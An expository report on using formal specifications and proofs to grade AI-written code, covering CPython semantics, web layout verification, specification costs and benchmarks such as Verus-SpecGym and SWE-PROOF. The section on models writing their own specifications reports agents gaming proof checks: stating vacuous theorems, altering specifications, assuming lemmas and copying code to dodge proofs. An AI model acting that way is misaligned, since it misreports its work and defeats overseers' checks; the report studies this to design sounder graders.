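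Smart contracts are programs that manage assets on a blockchain. Every computer on the network must get the same result from running them, so the platform must define each operation exactly. Many contracts also follow a common token standard, with rules similar to the specification of `Transfer`. The languages used to write contracts need checking too. With Claude's help, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of one such language, Move, in 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean. The work would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI.

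### Python, which has no exact standard

Python has a reference manual, but it leaves many unusual cases unspecified. In practice, the behavior of CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code, defines the language.

As part of the project that verified the kernel's zlib code, Claude used Rust to write an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved in Verus that it follows CPython's semantics. The proof relies on a formal description of those semantics, which could be wrong, so the team also ran over 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. According to OpenNET, the results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining differences, roughly 850, were all known edge cases.

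In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) are building a much larger description from CPython's own code. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 translate each C function into Lean line by line, including how its integers wrap around. They test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviews the result. So far, 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython. The Lean code is 613,318 lines long and includes 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

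A faithful copy has to include CPython's bugs, just as a program equivalent to the old midpoint has to overflow. The proofs helped expose these bugs because a proof has to cover every case, including the ones the manual omits. They led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Anyone using the copy to grade a new interpreter would have to decide which of these behaviours to keep.

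A formal specification that can run is useful even without a proof about the final program. Amazon Web Services has a Lean specification of Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and Tan notes that developers test the production Rust code against it. Tolmach and Klaus recommend formal models for fuzzing and regression tests (which check that a change has not broken anything) for the same reason.

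### Why these specifications already exist

Most of these domains have exact rules because separately written programs must agree. A browser has to decompress pages from any server, and two phones have to derive the same encryption key. People wrote the rules down, often with sample data, long before anyone planned to prove a program correct. The programs output numbers or bytes that a computer can compare, and the rules change slowly enough for thousands of programs to share one formalisation.

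Python's results are just as easy to compare, but one implementation dominates, so Python's developers could manage without an exact definition of the language. Most business software also has only one implementation, and its rules often change every few months.

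## Software whose correctness depends on human judgement

A company can write most of its business rules in formal logic once it has settled them. It is less obvious how to specify a clear settings screen, a good search ranking or a helpful summary. People often describe such software as depending on human judgement, a description that covers three different kinds of requirement.

### Unsettled, vague and human requirements

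A requirement is unsettled if nobody has decided it or the people responsible disagree. For example, a settings screen needs a rule for whether strangers can see a new user's profile. Once someone chooses the rule, it can be written in one line of logic.

A vague requirement has general support but no exact threshold. Everyone may agree that a page should feel fast, and someone can make this exact by requiring a response to every click within 100 milliseconds. The number is slightly arbitrary, since nobody would notice one more millisecond. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard, contain many choices of this kind. For ordinary text to count as readable, its contrast with the background must satisfy:

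```
(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)  ≥  4.5
```

L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, both measured from 0 for black to 1 for white. One shade of grey on white scores 4.54 and passes, while the next lighter shade scores 4.48 and fails, though few readers could tell the two apart.

Other requirements refer to human reactions, and checking them takes people even when the requirement sets an exact threshold. An example is "After reading the summary, 80% of readers can answer five questions about the article."

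| Program | Unsettled | Vague | About human reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings screen | Whether new profiles start out public | Changes take effect quickly | Users understand what each switch does |
| Search ranking | Whether a newer page should outrank a more popular one | Results are up to date | The top result is what the searcher wanted |
| Text summariser | Whether to include minor objections | The summary is short | Readers find the summary helpful |

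### The argument against formal grading

The argument that nobody can formally grade such programs has three premises:

1. A verifier can grade a program only against requirements that someone has stated in logic.
2. The requirements that matter for these programs are about human reactions.
3. Nobody can state human reactions in logic.

Keles argues for a similar conclusion by comparing a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Seat designers can draw on guidelines, customer demands and taste, but they have no formula for a good seat. Keles accepts that people can prove some attributes of an interface, but doubts that any single notion of correctness applies to it.

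Premise 1 is true, but it only prevents a verifier from grading the requirements that nobody has formalised. The conclusion follows only if a grade must cover every requirement. Few existing proofs would meet that standard. The seL4 proofs, for example, don't cover secrets that leak through timing.

Premise 3 is too strong, because a formula can substitute for a person's reaction, as the contrast rule does. A specification could even include a fixed neural network that scores summaries, and require a score above 0.8. This is a formal requirement because the network is only arithmetic, and a computer can check it by running the network on a summary. But it tests the network's score rather than readers' reactions. A model trained to satisfy it may learn to write summaries that score well without helping anyone, so someone has to keep comparing the scores with real readers' opinions.

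Premise 2 is the main problem because much of what these programs must do doesn't depend on people's reactions. A search engine should list each result once, in order of score, and leave out documents the searcher isn't allowed to see. A summariser should stay within its word limit and copy numbers correctly. A saved setting should remain after the user reloads the page. A verifier could check all of this, given a suitable model of the environment, although a summariser that always returned the article's opening sentence might pass.

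### Page layout

Developers describe how a web page should look in CSS, a language of layout rules, and the browser calculates where each box goes. *Automated Reasoning for Web Page Layout* (Panchekha and Torlak, 2016) presented the first machine-readable formal model of a substantial part of CSS. Its system, Cassius, translates questions about layout into linear arithmetic, which solvers handle well.

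Suppose a settings screen has a label next to a Save button. The label's width is eight times the font size f, and the button is always 120 pixels wide. The button stays on the screen if:

```
for every screen width w ≥ 320 and font size f from 16 to 32:
    8f + 120 ≤ w
```

At the usual font size of 16, the row needs 248 pixels and fits every phone in this range. If a user with poor eyesight doubles the font size, the row needs 376 pixels, and part of the button is out of view on the narrowest screen. A test at the default size would miss this, but a solver finds it easily.

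Panchekha's thesis (2019), also titled *Automated Reasoning for Web Page Layout*, describes VizAssert, which uses the Cassius model to verify properties like this one across a range of screen sizes and user preferences. VizAssert analyses a whole page at once, so it is slow on large pages. *Modular verification of web page layout* (Panchekha, Ernst and colleagues, 2019) therefore splits a page into components, each with its own specification. The specification can include assumptions about the component's surroundings, such as a minimum width, much as a method has preconditions. On one large page, this made verification 13 to 1,469 times faster than with existing tools and reduced the time from hours to seconds.

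Cassius models only part of CSS 2.1, which predates the flexible and grid layouts common on modern sites. Some newer tools avoid needing a model by checking pages in a real browser. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) tests a checker on 42 pages in three languages. Thirty of the pages have deliberate faults, such as pale text, tiny buttons or content too wide for a 320-pixel screen. The checker finds content that is too wide by resizing the browser to 320 pixels, which uses the browser's real layout rules but does not test other widths, such as 350 pixels. *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects* (2026) describes similar checks for pages in right-to-left languages such as Arabic, and reports a fault in the menus of Bulma, a CSS framework.

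Checks like these can't test whether the words on a page make sense. *AccessGuru* (2025) separates accessibility faults into missing or malformed code, bad layout, and text that is present but conveys nothing useful. A photograph described to blind users as "image" has the last kind of fault. Existing automatic tools had no checks for such faults, so the researchers looked for them by hand.

### Behaviour over time

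An interface must also respond correctly to long sequences of clicks. *Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) specifies this behaviour in temporal logic, with the same "always" and "eventually" operators as TLA+. The tool of the same name then performs hundreds of random actions in a browser and looks for a violation, so passing does not prove that the interface meets its specification.

"The menu is never disabled forever" is a liveness property, which no finite test can refute. If the test happens to stop while the menu is disabled, a simple checker would wrongly report a fault. Quickstrom's version of the logic adds numbers:

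```
□₁₀₀ ◇₅ menuEnabled
```

This makes the tool check the property from at least 100 states, and each time look through at least five states for an enabled menu before reporting a failure.

O'Connor and Wickström tested the tool on TodoMVC, a to-do list that developers have built with many web frameworks from one English description. Their formal version of the description is 300 lines long. Of 43 implementations, 20 had faults, including the project's three reference versions. In one case, a user could create an item, immediately edit it, erase its text and press Enter. The item disappeared, but came back when the user clicked "toggle all". With the default setting of 100, the tool found most faults reliably, and a correct application took about 42 seconds to test.

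Some of those verdicts depend on decisions that the English description left open. It defines which items appear when the user changes a filter, but gives no rule for a half-typed new item. O'Connor and Wickström assumed that the text should stay. The most common fault, found in four implementations, was losing this text after the filter changed or the last item was removed. The assumption is sensible, but a developer could reasonably object to failing because of an unpublished rule.

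Quickstrom's successor, Bombadil, lets developers write properties in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. An example in Wickström (2026), *There and Back Again*, requires every error message to disappear within five seconds, which turns a vague expectation into a rule that a computer can test. *WebTestPilot* (2026) uses a language model to translate written test steps into preconditions and postconditions about, for example, a shopping cart. This saves work, but a mistranslated step can cause a correct page to fail the test or a broken one to pass.

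### The rules behind the screen

It is also possible to prove the part of an application that decides what should happen, and leave the display outside the proof. LemmaScript translates annotated TypeScript into Dafny or Lean for this purpose. Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)* lists several applications with verified rules, including a booking site with the invariant:

```
for every slot j:   confirmed bookings for j  ≤  capacity of j
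```

The proof shows that no sequence of bookings and cancellations can overfill a slot, and that a repeated request from the same user doesn't take a second place. It doesn't cover the screen, logins, network or database. The page could still show three free places when there are none, although the server would refuse the booking.

Proofs can also help with rankings. Rallly, an application for choosing meeting times, ranks each option by how many people can attend, and uses the number of definite "yes" votes to break ties. It combines the two into one score:

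```
score = (yes + if_need_be) × 1000 + yes
```

Midspiral's proof that the tie-breaker works needed fewer than 1,000 "yes" votes per option. Above that limit, the formula can put the wrong option first:

| Option | Yes | If need be | Can attend | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002,000 |

Few meetings are that large, so the bug hardly matters. The proof doesn't show whether a day that 12 people could reluctantly manage is better than one that 11 people want. Another of Midspiral's examples generates colour palettes that follow rules of harmony, but somebody still has to look at the palette to decide whether it suits a website.

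The boundary between rules and reactions is especially clear in medical devices. *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2017) uses formal methods to show that a device's interface meets safety requirements about how people use it. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (Jean, 2025) applies a verifier to a model of the T34, a portable syringe pump. Safety guidance says that displays should show 5 ml, never 5.0 ml, which a tired nurse could misread as 50, and 0.5, never .5. Both rules are easy to formalise, and the pump's display follows them.

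After someone inserts a syringe, the same pump displays "Check Syringe" above "Loaded Correctly". Jean points out that an inexperienced user may take the top line as an instruction to check a syringe that is already in place. A verifier could prove that the message appears exactly when the sensors detect a correctly loaded syringe, but the message would be just as confusing.

Many interface languages also lack the formal definition that such proofs need. *Reactive Semantics for User Interface Description Languages* (Pesin, Picard and Allignol, 2025) formally defines a small interface language in Rocq, based on one that developers use for safety-critical displays. In the paper's example, a button that lowers a counter switches off when the counter reaches 0. The definition covers when the button works, but treats rectangles and text as ordinary components with no special meaning. The paper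 leaves a proof that the compiler follows the definition to future work.

### Speed, memory and maintainability

Some requirements concern the program itself instead of its results. Running time has a formal treatment if one counts steps. For `Max`, a ghost result can count comparisons between elements:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int, ghost steps: nat)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures steps <= a.Length - 1
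```

The body adds one to `steps` at each comparison, and the loop needs the extra invariant `steps == i - 1`. The grader has to insert the counting code automatically, because a model that wrote it could leave `steps` at 0. A suitable limit for sorting n elements is n log₂ n comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up, which allows 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 elements. Merge sort stays below this limit, while bubble sort can need 499,500 comparisons. Such a bound would also catch some of the simpler algorithms that models substituted in AlgoVeri.

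A program's running time in milliseconds depends on the processor as well as the number of steps. Engineers who build aircraft controllers calculate worst-case times, but they favour processors with predictable timing. A web page shares a phone with other applications and waits for a network, so developers measure its speed instead of calculating it.

A specification can limit memory use in a similar way, by capping a counter that rises when the program allocates memory and falls when it frees memory. A limit on recursion depth could have exposed the stack overflow in Verdi.

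Maintainability has no comparable definition, because it depends on how much work future changes will take, and nobody knows yet what those changes will be. Some rules about fitting into a codebase are exact, however. One of Midspiral's tools enforces rules such as "the interface must never reach the database code". Many checkers look only at direct imports and would miss an interface file that imports a service file that imports the database. Midspiral proved that its tool finds every such chain if the list of imports is right. Code that follows these rules can still be hard to maintain, for example because its functions have misleading names.

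### Judges, rubrics and mixed grades

Human reviewers, language models or both grade whatever the specification leaves out. They often work from a rubric, a list of separate questions with points for each. A rubric for summaries might give points for including the main finding, mentioning important doubts and making sense to a non-specialist. Rubrics make grades more consistent and easier to dispute, but answering each question still takes judgement. Human review is slow. Model judges are much cheaper, but they often favour longer answers, and their preference between two answers may change when the order is reversed.

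Models can also operate the software they judge. The agent in *GUISpector* (2025) explores an interface, checks it against requirements written in ordinary English and returns feedback. Such an agent can assess requirements that nobody has formalised, but its verdict doesn't prove that the software meets them.

Many rubric questions don't need a judge. *AesCode* (2026), a paper about models that write attractive pages, includes six automatic checks in its reward. A blank page scores zero for execution, and a page with N serious script errors scores exp(−0.4N), which is 0.67 for one error and 0.14 for five. Other checks look for missing text, content outside the page and wrong data in charts. The layout check compares the positions of text with those in a reference design, so its score still depends on the taste of the person who chose the reference.

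A mixed grade proves what it can and leaves the rest to a judge:

```
grade = 0                 if a proof or required check fails
grade = judge's score     otherwise
```

Averaging the two would be a mistake, because a well-written summary could then make up for a wrong drug dose. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* applies a similar rule to changes in existing software, rejecting any repair that makes a page fail a check it previously passed. A judge can then compare the remaining repairs.

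How much a mixed grade can prove depends on how the program is organised. If booking rules are scattered through the code for buttons and pages, there is no core to verify. Midspiral's booking site keeps its rules in one file, which both the browser and the server use. The connection between that file and the screen still needs tests, such as clicking "Book" and checking that the number of free places falls by one.

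When a training grade combines proofs with a judge's score, a model that reliably passes the proofs can raise its grade only by getting a higher score from the judge. Any bias in the judge then has more influence on what the model learns, so the judge's scores should still be compared regularly with those of human reviewers, even when most of the program has a proof.

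## What it costs to write a specification

Many people who work on verification now think that specifications, more than proofs, limit how much code can be graded formally. Their argument has four steps:

1. Proofs used to be the main expense of formal verification.
2. Language models have made proofs cheap.
3. A grader needs a specification that the graded model did not write to suit itself.
4. Someone must check that the specification says what its author meant.

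If all four are true, most of the cost of grading another program is now the cost of writing and checking its specification.

### When proofs were the main expense

seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, while its proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the work on reusable tools and libraries. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the total cost of this kind of verification at about five times that of good ordinary engineering.

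*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of its statement, across 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. Staples and Jeffery (2014) found that effort in person-weeks rose in proportion to lines of proof. Together, these results suggest that a statement twice as long took about four times as much work to prove.

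A sorting function shows why a longer specification costs more even if the code stays the same. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) starts with a specification that requires the output to be in order, have the same length as the input, and contain only numbers from the input. A program that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 satisfies it. To exclude that program, the specification must also require each number to appear equally often in both lists, which makes the proof longer. The same post compares several verified systems, in thousands of lines:

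| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Lines of proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 9.5 |

Ironclad used Dafny, whose solver did part of the proving, and the other three used proof assistants. The figure for seL4 includes only handwritten proofs.

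Specifications were already a problem for some projects. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eleven people said that verification works only when the requirements are well defined, seven said that requirements are hard to express formally, and five had trouble choosing how strong to make a specification. One called "transcribing the user intent" the bottleneck. Twelve named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts of verification.

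These counts show how many interviewees raised a subject, which is a poor guide to how much time it took. More than half of them also develop verification tools, so they may find proofs easier than most programmers would.

### What proofs cost now

Claude Opus 5.5 proved the VeriContest theorems for a median of $1.20 each. Proofs about larger systems cost more. A standard task in VeruSAGE-Bench cost about $14 with an older model.

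*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes a less encouraging experience. Spiwack wrote specifications in Rocq for a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and had an agent write nearly all the code and proofs. Spiwack guesses that the proofs used roughly 100 times as many tokens as the code, and they often exhausted a week's allowance in under two days. Cheaper models gave disastrous results. The project went faster than writing the program and proofs by hand, but slower than writing only the program.

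Part of the delay came from the specification. The solver's main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack left out some conditions, so the agent spent a long time trying to prove something that could not be proved. A mistake in a specification can therefore add a lot of work to the proof too, even if correct statements take little work to prove. This was one small project, and Spiwack's company sells related services.

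### Letting a model write its own specification

Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken what it must prove. They give an example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately wrong piece of algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, so a faithful translation should be impossible to prove. The model wrote:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
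```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuous and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Spiwack's agent altered specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once copied the whole program to avoid proving that a reorganised version was correct. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports that Claude took no such shortcuts, and that when a mistaken definition had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the intended, stronger version. Neither project trained a model to get proofs accepted. Such training would increase the incentive to take shortcuts.

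A model could write the specification instead of a human. This could be a different model from the one that writes the program, or the same model in a separate session before anyone asks it for the program. Whether this works depends on how often models write correct specifications.

### Verus-SpecGym

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 581 problems from Codeforces. For each problem, an agent received the English statement and had to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. It could check them against three sample tests and had up to $2.50 and 75 minutes.

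The four kinds of hidden tests checked whether a specification accepted valid inputs, accepted correct outputs, rejected invalid inputs, and rejected wrong outputs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every test, and each problem had about 234 tests on average.

Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces competitors write to break one another's programs. If a hack made a program return a wrong answer, that answer became a test of whether the specification would reject it.

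Verus specifications are written for a verifier and normally can't run on a particular input. Agarwal and colleagues therefore extended a Verus feature that turns a specification into a Rust function. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the test case. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator runs the function. This method doesn't need an expert's reference specification or a language-model judge.

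| Model | Passed all tests | Accepted everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The right-hand column excludes the tests that a specification should reject. GPT-5.3 Codex has the largest gap between the columns, so many of its specifications were too weak.

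A model that can solve a problem may still write an incorrect specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems with one right answer per input for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python. It was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but failed a test.

The open-weight models often failed because their specifications didn't compile or used features the evaluator couldn't run, rather than because they misunderstood the problem. At least one model passed on 86% or more of the problems, so most of them were feasible. These models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

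Opus 4.6 did much better in the CLEVER audit by Sosso and colleagues. In one run with a short prompt, its specifications for 91% of the problems passed the audit. A short guide drawn from that run, together with example inputs and outputs, raised this to 97.5%. However, CLEVER's problems are generally easier than those on Codeforces, and the audit could miss errors that hidden tests would catch.

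### Failures caused by the test harness

The harness, the code that runs the tests, can also be at fault when a model scores badly. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, combined the 350 tasks in VERINA and CLEVER and had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications with four different setups. Behavioural tests were available only for VERINA, where the four setups made 756 attempts:

| Recorded result | Attempts |
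|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 185 |
| Failed, with an error in the harness | 357 |
| Failed, without enough evidence to show that the specification was wrong | 112 |
| No result | 102 |

Of the 469 recorded failures, 76% involved harness errors, and none was a confirmed mistake in a specification. In one setup, 173 of 189 specifications compiled but none passed, and all 165 recorded failures involved harness errors. A leaderboard based on these results would have scored that setup zero.

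One task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. The model's specification forbade duplicates, so it excluded the wrong answer 2, 2, 5 for the input 5, 2, 2, 5. But Lean could not evaluate the whole condition automatically, and the harness recorded this as a failure to reject the answer. The specification scored 0 out of 15 on wrong outputs.

A harness can also accept a bad specification. Nair and colleagues wrote their own specifications for a function that returns any integer greater than x. One had the correct postcondition but the precondition `False`, which made the specification vacuous. It still scored 100% on both correct and wrong outputs because the tests checked only the postcondition. The experiment doesn't show how often models make this mistake, but it shows that preconditions need their own tests.

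### Checking a formalisation by hand

Dalal's project shows how much work remains after a model has written the definitions. Succinct, a cryptography company, had developed VEIL, a method for adding privacy to a type of cryptographic proof. Nobody had peer-reviewed the roughly 30 pages of arguments for VEIL's security. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote the definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean.

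The people involved spent one to two times as long formalising the paper as they had writing it. Dalal says that formalising such work often takes ten times as long. The proofs needed little attention, because Lean rejects a wrong proof. Most of the human time went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Dalal estimates that reviewing these for a full cryptographic protocol can mean checking a thousand lines of Lean.

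Some mistakes were easy to miss. Claude repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is like changing "every lock has a key that opens it" to "there is a key that opens every lock". It also defined attackers who lacked information that a real attacker would have by that stage, so a theorem about them would prove too little. It could not find a good definition of an interactive protocol, so the team had to design that definition by hand.

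The team found most of these problems only after building a page that showed the English and Lean statements side by side. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions by hand and using the model only for proofs. The project was still worthwhile because it exposed an error in the paper, which claimed perfect privacy for a protocol that allows a negligible leak.

Keles argues that this kind of review will become the main difficulty. A person can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, but a claim about every possible input can fail because of one bad definition. Readers used to trust projects such as seL4 partly because experts had studied them for years. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those experts can study.

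Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification sells verification services, make a similar case about modelling. Before anyone can verify a queue shared by several threads, someone must decide whether memory allocation can fail, which operations are atomic, and whether the queue must return items in the order they arrived. If one of those choices is wrong, a valid proof can still be useless. They also warn that when an AI model translates a program into Lean by reading it, the proof is about the translation, which may omit an error path.

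The work of Theorem and Anthropic supports a more optimistic view, that many proofs can share much of the effort of writing and checking specifications. Their no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests share one form of statement and one model of the machine, so reviewers need to check those only once. Theorem's *lf-lean* likewise used one generator for 1,276 statements. Keles agrees that proofs about machine code remove the need to trust compilers, but thinks the remaining model of the processor and Linux is very large.

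Both sides may be right about different software. Sharing works well when many programs have the same requirement, such as never crashing or matching an older version. It helps much less with a payroll system, whose rules apply to one company.

### When requirements change

Suppose the bank that uses `Transfer` decides to let customers overdraw their accounts by up to 100. Only one line of the specification changes:

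```
old:  requires 0 <= amount <= from.balance
new:  requires 0 <= amount <= from.balance + 100
```

Other parts of the bank's software may rely on balances never being negative. Their proofs will now fail, and someone must decide, for example, whether the bank charges interest on a negative balance.

Of the 29 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, twelve mentioned the problem of maintaining proofs, and eight complained of unstable proofs, which may break after a small change elsewhere. Brugger and colleagues report a general preference for verifying code that has stopped changing.

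Models have made this easier. Spiwack found the agent good at carrying a change through all the affected proofs. But important statements may change at the same time, and a reader can easily miss those changes among thousands of lines of new proof. Spiwack suggests keeping such statements in a separate place, with only trivial proofs around them, so that any change stands out.

### A budget for 500 tasks

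Little published data exists on how long specifications take to write. For CLEVER, people spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it, and some took over an hour. Ye and colleagues had at least two people review each VERINA task, whose specifications have a median length of four lines, but do not report how long the work took.

CLEVER's 40 minutes per specification were not enough, since the later audit found faults in half of the specifications. The total time comes to about 80 minutes for each specification without a fault in it or its helper functions.

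The budget below is for 500 short functions. It assumes that experts cost $100 an hour and that an audit by agents costs $10 per task.

| | Experts write | A model writes, experts review | One generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 208 hours | $1,250 | 160 hours |
| Review | 125 hours | 125 hours | 46 hours |
| Audit by agents | $5,000 | $5,000 | – |
| Repairs | 167 hours | 74 hours | – |
| **Expert time** | **500 hours** | **199 hours** | **206 hours** |
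| **Total cost** | **$55,000** | **$26,000** | **$21,000** |

The expert plan uses CLEVER's times and assumes that half of the specifications need another 40 minutes. The model plan uses the spending limit and best score from Verus-SpecGym, so 111 specifications need rewriting. The generator plan allows 40 hours to review the generator and 15 minutes to check each of 25 sample tasks. Its 200 hours for writing and reviewing the generator are a guess, because Theorem's published figure of 15 hours excludes that work.

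For 500 tasks, the generator costs about as much as having a model write each specification. For 5,000 tasks, it would still cost about $21,000, while the model plan would cost about $260,000 and the expert plan $550,000. However, the generator only works if all the tasks have the same kind of requirement, and a mistake in it could affect every task.

The totals also assume that the review and audit find every fault. If they missed a fifth of the model's 111 faulty specifications, about 22 bad tasks would remain. None of these figures would apply to large systems such as the Anvil controllers, whose specifications are far longer.

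Proofs may still cost more than specifications in training, because a specification is written once but a model may attempt the same task many times. At $1.20 per proof, 100 attempts at each of 500 tasks would cost $60,000, more than any of the three plans. But a developer can buy more computing power fairly easily, while people who can review a formal specification are scarce. In the interviews, 19 of the 29 practitioners said that the expertise needed for verification is holding back its adoption.

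## Whether formally graded tasks represent real programming work

Scores on formally graded tasks could matter to an ordinary software team if the tasks resemble the team's own work, or if the scores predict success at that work even though the tasks look different. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether the tasks resemble ordinary work, but very little on whether the scores predict success at it.

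### What people use coding agents for

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorts about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 by main purpose. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement and does not come from Anthropic.

| Main purpose | Share of sessions | What a verifier could grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% | The corrected behaviour |
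| Writing new code | 25% | The new code |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 17% | Very little without a model of the whole system |
| Planning a change or exploring existing code | 14% | Nothing, since there is no new program |
| Analysing data or writing documents | 13% | Perhaps the calculations |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% | Perhaps the tests |

So only a little over half of the sessions mainly produce code that a verifier could grade, even if someone could specify all of it. The mix is also moving away from such work. Over the seven months, fixing fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and documents roughly doubled to 20%.

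*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied individual requests instead of whole sessions, using 229,000 prompts from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The most common classifiable request was to explain existing code (18%), followed by managing versions of the code (13%), writing new code (12%) and debugging (12%). These developers are early adopters, and most of them used Claude Code, so both sets of figures may be poor evidence about people who use other tools.

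Real programming work also covers different subjects from the benchmarks. The Claude Code topics that decline most at weekends include backend architecture, API debugging and data storage, according to the June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026). These topics are probably the ones most closely tied to paid work, and they usually involve databases and outside services, which the short functions in most verified-code benchmarks never use.

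Real requests also tend to start out vague. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 code-editor sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went. In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about half of all turns. A formally graded task instead has an exact requirement that never changes. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding English descriptions to their vericoding tasks did not significantly change scores, so those tasks hardly test whether a model can work out what a user wants.

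### How 500 GitHub issues received specifications

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of whether AI agents can fix real software. It has 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, and nearly half of the issues come from the web framework Django. For each issue, the agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests check whether the patch works. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) produced a formal specification for each of the 500 issues.

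In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram. It had calculated the bounds of the plot from a simplified set of points, which could leave out the highest one. The specification in Lean is roughly:

```
match result with
| none => verts = []
| some (xmin, xmax, ymin, ymax) =>
    verts ≠ [] ∧
    (∀ v ∈ verts, xmin ≤ v.1 ∧ v.1 ≤ xmax ∧
                  ymin ≤ v.2 ∧ v.2 ≤ ymax) ∧
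    (∃ a ∈ verts, a.1 = xmin) ∧ (∃ b ∈ verts, b.1 = xmax) ∧
    (∃ c ∈ verts, c.2 = ymin) ∧ (∃ d ∈ verts, d.2 = ymax)
```

`verts` is the list of points, and `v.1` and `v.2` are a point's coordinates. The conditions from `Max` apply to each side of a box, so no point lies beyond the side and at least one point lies on it.

The corrected code calls another function, `sampledVertices`, which the patch doesn't change. Modelling that function and everything it calls would take too much work, so Ma and colleagues use an axiom that states only what the proof needs:

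```
axiom sampledVertices_keepall :
  ∀ verts, sampledVertices verts false = verts
```

With `false`, the function skips simplification and returns every point in order. The axiom doesn't specify what happens when simplification is on, so nobody can prove the old code correct. The last step is to write the corrected function in Lean, as a loop that widens the box to include each point, and prove that it meets the specification.

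Ma and colleagues repeated this with three verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, a small language inside Lean that uses an SMT solver; and Lean by itself. For 350 of the 500 issues, none of the three versions needed an axiom. The Lean versions needed only three axioms in total, because a Lean theorem can often cover every possible behaviour of an unchanged function. None of those axioms concerns Matplotlib, so the released version of the example must handle `sampledVertices` in some other way.

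AI agents wrote the specifications and could see the correct patch and the hidden tests. An issue entered the benchmark only after its specification passed two sets of checks. In the mechanical checks, the verifier had to accept the corrected program, reject the original bug, and reject nearly all copies of the program with one small change.

In the adversarial checks, other agents looked for an incorrect program that passes verification, a correct program that fails it, or an input for which an axiom is false. The verifier or the project's real code settled most of these disputes, so an agent could not reject a specification just by calling it weak. Ma and colleagues also compared their models of the corrected code with the real code on 129.8 million inputs and found no differences.

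### What a correct specification changed

Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8. The ranges cover the three verifiers.

| What the agent had | Issues that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| Also the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
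| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The hidden tests missed many differences between the agent's patches and the correct ones. For each patch that had passed, auditing agents tried to write a new test that the correct patch passes and the agent's patch fails. They succeeded for 134 of 425 patches, or 32%. (Ma and colleagues give the figure as 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 issues.)

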